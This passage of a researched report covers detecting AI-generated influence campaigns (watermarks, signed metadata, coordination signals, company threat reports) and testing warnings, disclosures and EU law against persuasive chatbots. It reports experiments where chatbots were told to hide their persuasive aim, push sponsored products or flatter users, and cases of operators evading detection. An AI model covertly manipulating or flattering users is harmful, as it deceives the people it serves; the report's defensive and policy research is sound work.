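In the first column of the table, the detector flags 5.45% of all posts. The estimate is (5.45 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 5%, which matches the true share. When the material is rare, a small mistake about the false alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the detector in the second column really flagged 1.1% of ordinary posts instead of 1%, the estimate would be 0.2%, twice the true share.

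Judging whether a particular author used AI requires more evidence than a detector score. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Schnell points out that classifying a text as machine-like is a different task from certifying who wrote it and under what conditions. Drafts and an account of how the author worked would be better evidence for the latter.

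### Watermarks and signed metadata

Detectors look for traces that AI leaves by accident, but developers can also add one on purpose, called a watermark. In one common method for text, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half before each new word, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how many words come from the favoured half.

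In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words would come by chance from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favors. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more, so a count that high is strong evidence of a watermark. In a 20-word post, the same proportion is 13 words, and 13 or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Watermark detection has an advantage over other methods because its false alarm rate is easy to calculate in advance, but it works less well on short posts and on answers that leave little choice of words, such as a list of dates.

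To watermark an image, software makes tiny changes across many pixels. Developers train a second program to find the pattern, even in cropped or compressed copies. Heavy editing can still destroy the watermark, just as thorough rewriting can remove one from text.

Signed metadata records where a file came from. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or an AI image generator attaches a record of how it made the file. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content and a signature that only the holder of a private key can produce. Editing software can add its own signed entry. If someone changes the content without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches, and verification software reports the mismatch.

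Metadata is easy to lose. Screenshots don't include it, and some websites remove it from uploaded files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that people running influence operations removed metadata before delivering their material. A watermark is harder to strip because it is part of the image or text itself, so the two methods work better together.

Watermarks and labels depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the content. Even where the law requires labels, someone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually turn the watermark off. If people came to expect a label on all AI content, they might also trust unlabelled fakes more. These tools are therefore better at confirming the origin of material from people who want to be open about it than at exposing people who don't.

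Neither tool checks whether content is true. A genuine photograph of a flood keeps a valid signature when someone posts it with the wrong date and place. Full Fact found that people mislead others more often by misusing genuine information than by fabricating it, which suggests that this limit matters a great deal.

### Looking for coordination

Investigators can look for a campaign without knowing whether AI wrote any of it. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* argues that a single post rarely contains enough evidence, and that finding out who paid for a campaign may take too long. It recommends grouping the posts, accounts and websites that seem to belong together, and starting to respond before anyone knows who runs them.

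Timing can connect accounts that appear unrelated. If three independent websites each published one article a day at a random time, all three articles would appear within the same three minutes about once in 200 years. But a press release can prompt dozens of real newsrooms to publish almost at once, so investigators need to rule out shared causes like this.

Software can find messages that make the same point in different words by converting each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "the toll will ruin local shops" would be grouped with "high street traders can't survive this charge". This helps detect AI campaigns that reword their messages to avoid a search for exact copies. But it also groups together people who simply agree, and the better the software recognises meaning, the more genuine supporters it will include.

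Reused infrastructure is often stronger evidence of coordination, because people who merely agree with each other rarely use the same server. Investigators compare where sites are hosted, when they were registered, and who manages their social media pages. OpenAI found six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and had all been registered on October 14 or 15, 2025. Four of the pages showed their managers' locations, none of which were in Argentina.

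Campaigns also leave links between their posts on different platforms. OpenAI traced a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, through a hashtag and a set of images that appeared on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The operators later changed the hashtag to more natural Japanese, but a YouTube channel posted the same video under both hashtags.

Anthropic combined several of these signals to connect about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites looked independent and published in about 20 languages, but they were registered within ten weeks of one another and hosted together. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. More than 250 accounts that promoted the sites were created at about the same time.

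None of these signals is proof on its own. A real protest movement may also produce a burst of new accounts, similar messages and links across platforms. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* therefore asks analysts to consider innocent explanations and to judge their confidence separately from the possible harm. Weak evidence of a campaign that could lead to violence may justify urgent monitoring, but not public accusations. The procedure is a proposal that its author has not yet tested, and it has no error rates comparable to those for text detectors.

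### What AI companies can see

An AI company may see the people behind a campaign choosing targets, inventing fake journalists and asking for a hundred versions of a comment before a social media platform sees any posts. Anthropic says this often lets it act before a campaign gets going, but that it can't see what happens once the material is live. Companies also have to look beyond single requests, since asking for ten comments on a news story can be innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore describes a focus on patterns of behaviour.

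Some operators also use ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked it to polish work reports, and those reports revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection. In a case from February 2026, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit reports on "cyber special operations". These reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. One tactic was to flood critics' conversations with praise for the government or irrelevant material, much as the officials in Zhanggong had done in 2013. Outsiders could not have learned this from the posts alone, although OpenAI could confirm only parts of it.

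Both companies rate each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, from one, for material confined to a single community on one platform, to six.

| Operation | What it produced | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news sites, Anthropic | At least 8,913 articles | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform, Anthropic | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | 2 |
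| Posts linked to the Russian network Rybar, OpenAI | Batches of comments for X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | 3 |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina, OpenAI | News articles and comments | Few reactions on Facebook, but some articles on regional news sites | 4 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic, Anthropic | Daily news content | FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |

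Reach depended much more on distribution than on volume. The Rybar posts come close to a natural experiment, because the operator generated seven in a single request and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The post with the most views came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest came from an account with 827. This supports the view that distribution is the main limit on fake content, though it limits an operator much less if they already control a radio station or a popular account.

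Views don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and operators can inflate them. The Malaysian platform let its users set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic case in which more than 100 automated accounts reached tens of thousands of real ones, but that figure doesn't show how many people they persuaded.

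Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases to publish, and companies can report only operations they have caught, so the table omits any successful campaign that nobody noticed. Companies also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work, though Anthropic and OpenAI both admit to failures and to depending on outsiders. Anthropic found the radio operation through a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and OpenAI began investigating another Russian campaign in Africa after a lead from Meta.

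Blocking an operator may only send them elsewhere. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi in mid-October 2025, but this did not stop the campaign. By the end of the month, the same user was asking ChatGPT to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found little sign that it worked. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular image on Pixiv had 108.

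Platforms could ask AI companies to search their records for suspicious posts, if they knew which company to ask. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, no model correctly identified the developer of more than 35% of texts. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, so short posts would probably be harder to trace. The operators behind the Chinese reports also ran open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own equipment, so no AI company has records of the text those models produced.

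## What reduces the effect: warnings, disclosure, accuracy rules and limits on volume

Detecting a misleading chatbot or campaign protects people only if someone then warns them, changes how the chatbot answers, or limits how much anyone can send. Researchers have tested warnings the most, and how well a warning works depends heavily on what people learn from it.

### Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI, or what it is for

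An identity disclosure tells users that they are talking to an AI. An intent disclosure also tells them what the chatbot has been instructed to persuade them of, and how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two in late July 2026 (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). In their experiment, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with an OpenAI model that followed Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive in the 2025 experiments.

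All participants knew the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group received no other notice. A second saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the conversation, and a banner during it. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. Almost 98% of the people who saw the AI label remembered it, but it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group said they had talked to an AI. Of the people who saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered one.

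A label might be more useful in a social media feed, where it is harder to tell who wrote a post. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on synthetic posts changed people's beliefs about AI involvement but had little effect on how they engaged with the posts.

People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 versus 3.0). They probably saw about as many claims as others did, so the disclosure seems to have changed how they treated them. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, which gives campaigns a reason to avoid disclosure.

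The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People may have reacted to the chatbot's aim, its method, or its instructions to hide that aim. An honest campaign's chatbot would have no such instructions to disclose, so disclosure might reduce its influence less.

### General warnings

A warning can also describe chatbots in general, without revealing anything about the one in use. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

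In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side it would take. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. Knowing which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance.

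"About half" is only a rough guide, because the answer depends on how one averages the results. The warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which would be a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently.

The general warning does not require the manipulator's cooperation, so a school or a browser maker could show it to people. Together, the two studies suggest that people need to know a chatbot may be arguing for one side, which they can't learn from an AI label.

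### Naming tactics as they appear

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported a test of a more detailed warning, using an interface they built called DISARM that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money.

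About half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the tactic's name, how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve. These participants moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for those without these warnings, a reduction of 78%.

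The same protection is not yet available for ordinary chatbots. DISARM read the tactic that the researchers' chatbot chose before writing each reply. An outsider would need software that recognises tactics from the text alone. When the researchers tested this approach on 100 replies, the software agreed with two human judges barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49).

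DISARM also looked for tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help against flooding. A warning about flooding might be easier to build, because software can already count claims about as well as professional fact-checkers and wouldn't need to see the chatbot's plan. An interface could show a user that a chatbot had made 25 claims for a toll and none against it, though someone would have to test whether this changed anyone's mind.

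Such an interface must also avoid flooding the user with information. An early version of DISARM had a panel that listed every tactic found so far, but the 12 people who tried it mostly ignored the panel because it contained too much information. The researchers replaced it with a short summary.

### When warnings make little difference

In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored. With a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that promoted them, 61.2% did. When the chatbot's users saw a warning before the task and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the figure was 55.5%, but this difference could be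 due to chance.

Warnings also did little to reduce the influence of flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it barely changed how sure they were that they were in the right and made them no more willing to repair the relationship.

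| Notice | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 13.1-point change, against 12.6 without it |
| Aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 6.3-point change, against 12.6 without it |
| Warning about chatbots, sometimes with the side taken | Orchinik and Rand | About 48% less change |
| Tags naming each tactic | Smith and colleagues | 3.3-point change, against 15.3 without them |
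| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | Salvi and colleagues | 55.5% chose a sponsored book, against 61.2% without them |
| Warning about flattery | Ibrahim and colleagues | No reliable change in influence |

One possible explanation is that warnings help people defend an opinion they already hold. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot usually argued against the participant's view. Someone choosing a book may have no view to defend, and someone told they were right in an argument may not want to resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the intent disclosure worked better on people who initially opposed the policy, so their results don't clearly support this explanation. If it is right, warnings would give little protection to a voter who asks about an unfamiliar local measure.

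### Three objections to warnings

**People may stop noticing warnings.** These experiments tested warnings in a single session, but a chatbot user could see the same one every day. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers in a banner at the top of the page had the least influence of those tested, and some people took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people used its diagnostic advice. Showing warnings less often might help. A chatbot that showed one only when a conversation touched on politics would do so in about one conversation in 26 (3.9%), based on Zu's measurement.

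**A manipulator will not disclose an aim it wants to hide.** Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. Even then, a foreign operator running an open model could ignore the rule. General warnings don't depend on the manipulator's honesty, but users can't learn from them which chatbots have a hidden aim.

**Warnings may weaken accurate persuasion too.** Orchinik and Rand did not test this. The closest evidence is from *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 9.1 points among these people and by 10.9 points among those given the usual version, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could not reliably detect small reductions in the effect, but the researchers estimated at most a 3% chance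 that the notice had removed more than half of it.

Accurate debunking therefore seems to remain effective after the kind of disclosure that might halve the effect of one-sided political arguments. But the studies used different subjects, models and wording. A direct test would give the same warning to people about to hear accurate arguments and to people about to hear misleading ones.

Noticing one false claim may not make people more careful about the next. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by the advisor that was always wrong than by the one that was always right, but they trusted both advisors equally on the final question. A warning may have to help people spot mistakes and also explain what a mistake implies about the chatbot.

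### Changing how the chatbot answers

Developers can also change the chatbot itself, which protects users who ignore warnings. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, but such a rule would not constrain the toll chatbot, whose claims are all true. The rule can also deprive users of useful information if developers apply it too strictly. Someone with a rare disease may want to hear about a promising treatment that only one small study has tested. A chatbot limited to well-established facts would omit the treatment, whereas one that stated how strong the evidence was could include it.

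Shorter answers are easier to check because they contain fewer claims, but the evidence that they are less persuasive is mixed. Slowing and shortening an AI's replies made it less persuasive in the contest with debaters, but halving the length of replies did not detectably weaken an AI's debunking of conspiracy theories.

A limit on length also hurts people who want detail, such as someone comparing pension plans. A chatbot could instead give a short answer first and add detail when the user asks, but it could still pick its most one-sided claims for the short answer.

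Presenting both sides addresses omission more directly. In Velez and colleagues' pilot study, a balanced chatbot persuaded people less than a one-sided one. But if the toll chatbot matched its 25 claims with 25 opposing ones, users would have twice as much to read and check, so five claims on each side would be more practical. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead people when the evidence strongly favors one side. And a student preparing for a debate may have a good reason to want only one side.

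Smith and colleagues suggest that when a user asks for the other side or tells a chatbot to stop pushing, the chatbot should also drop its hidden aim and present competing views. This would let users get a fairer answer without having to prove that the chatbot was manipulating them. In their experiment, 5.5% of the messages from people using DISARM asked for a balanced or alternative view.

### What AI companies' policies say

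The leading companies have rules that cover some of this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It allows Claude to argue one side when a user asks for that, because the user then knows the argument is one-sided. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, barred its models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda, including by leaving out certain viewpoints. This rule fits the toll chatbot less clearly, because the agenda there is the operator's.

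Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation covers only severe harm, so a chatbot could omit every objection to a local toll and still fall far below it.

Experiments suggest that these policies do not reliably stop a business from using a chatbot to manipulate its customers. Salvi and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers, and found no significant differences in how well they persuaded people to choose sponsored books. When the researchers also told the models to hide what they were doing, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the OpenAI model also argued for the policies it was assigned when told to conceal its goal. Companies have since released newer models, and anyone can test whether those refuse such instructions.

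### Limits for institutions and platforms

A warning does little to help an institution that has to read what it receives. The institution needs fewer submissions or a quicker way to find the useful ones. The effort of writing submissions used to limit their number. Narayanan cites a Californian cybersecurity firm where AI cut the time needed to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds, so one employee can write 20 times as many. Institutions can make submitting somewhat harder again, but each way of doing so excludes people who have something useful to send.

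Requiring a deposit makes careless submissions expensive. Suppose a software project pays $500 for a real security flaw and asks for a $50 deposit, which it keeps if the report is worthless. Someone who sends AI-written guesses with a 5% chance of being right would expect to gain $25 per report without the deposit and to lose $22.50 with it. A careful researcher who is right 60% of the time would still expect to gain $280. But a student who cannot spare $50 might not report a serious flaw, and people may hesitate if they think the project will reject good reports. The curl project stopped paying for reports instead, which removes the reward for guessing but also for careful work.

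A limit on submissions per person burdens honest senders less, since few need to send hundreds of messages. But without identity checks, the limit is easy to evade, because software can invent names as fast as it writes messages. Under a limit of five comments each, the student who sent 7.7 million comments to the Federal Communications Commission would have needed 1.54 million names.

Identity checks make such limits harder to evade, but they exclude people without documents and people with reason to fear being named. Narayanan's list of channels that AI can flood includes tip lines for whistleblowers, who may stay silent if they have to identify themselves. An outside service could confirm that each sender is a different real person without passing on their name, but people would have to trust that service, and a campaign could still pay real people to submit its text.

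Ranking lets an institution accept everything but read the most promising items first. A post on the blog Data Leverage argues that communities which once judged work by its polish now have to look for signs of where it came from and whether it can be verified. For a software project, one such sign is a small program that reproduces the reported flaw, because a computer can run it before a volunteer reads anything. Ranking reports this way would disadvantage people who notice a flaw but cannot write the program.

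Ranking by reputation disadvantages newcomers, as it probably did on Freelancer.com. An institution can reduce this problem by choosing some of the applications it reads at random. If it receives 1,000 applications and can read 100, it could read the 80 from applicants with the best records and 20 chosen at random from the other 920. Each of those 920 applicants would then have about a 2% chance of being read, instead of none.

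Because a public consultation is usually meant to collect reasons and evidence, officials can also group comments that make the same argument and answer it once, however many people sent it. Sending a million copies would then gain a campaign very little. But people who sincerely want to show how many of them object would also lose influence. Officials could measure public opinion separately with a random survey, which a flood of comments cannot distort in the same way.

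### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has two articles that bear on flooding. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. As quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The German regulator's page on Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that several conditions must all be met. In outline, they are:

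1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the technique must have caused the distorted behaviour. The third condition covers effects as well as aims, so regulators do not always have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, part of an independent guide to the Act.

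A flood of mostly true claims could meet the second condition, because the law firm Freshfields describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, and a selection of true claims can mislead. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because the Act's Recital 29 describes significant harm mainly in terms of health and financial interests. Voting for a toll after a one-sided conversation is unlikely to qualify as significant harm, even if the voter would otherwise have opposed the toll.

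Misleading investment advice from a chatbot would be easier to prosecute than misleading political argument. Suppose a broker's chatbot makes 25 true claims about a fund's past gains, never mentions its risks, and persuades someone to invest their savings. If that person loses most of the money, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the chatbot impaired their decision and caused significant financial harm. EU consumer law also forbids businesses from misleading customers by omitting important information, but it does not cover political argument.

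### The EU's transparency rules

Article 50 of the Act requires transparency about AI but does not restrict what the AI argues. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the article has applied since August 2, 2026. Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes that companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. This kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

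Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The extra time did not apply to the chatbot notice or to the labelling of deepfakes, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark content at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

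Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, those who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A content farm could avoid the label by having an editor approve each article, although a serious review would slow it down. The marks that Article 50 requires in AI-generated text may help platforms recognise it, within the limits of watermarks. But Article 50 does not cap how much AI text anyone may publish, and thousands of labelled articles can crowd out a safety notice as effectively as unlabelled ones.

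The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, come closer to the disclosure that worked. Political advertisers must identify their adverts as political and name the sponsor. If they target people using personal data, they must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but propose it as a model for chatbot rules.

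None of these laws, therefore, seems to prevent what the toll chatbot does. Its true claims are unlikely to cause the kind of harm that Article 5 requires, a notice that it is an AI would satisfy Article 50, and the advertising rules do not apply to it. Requiring its operator to disclose its instructions would partly fix this, because users would learn that it was told to argue for the toll. They would still have to find the objections themselves.
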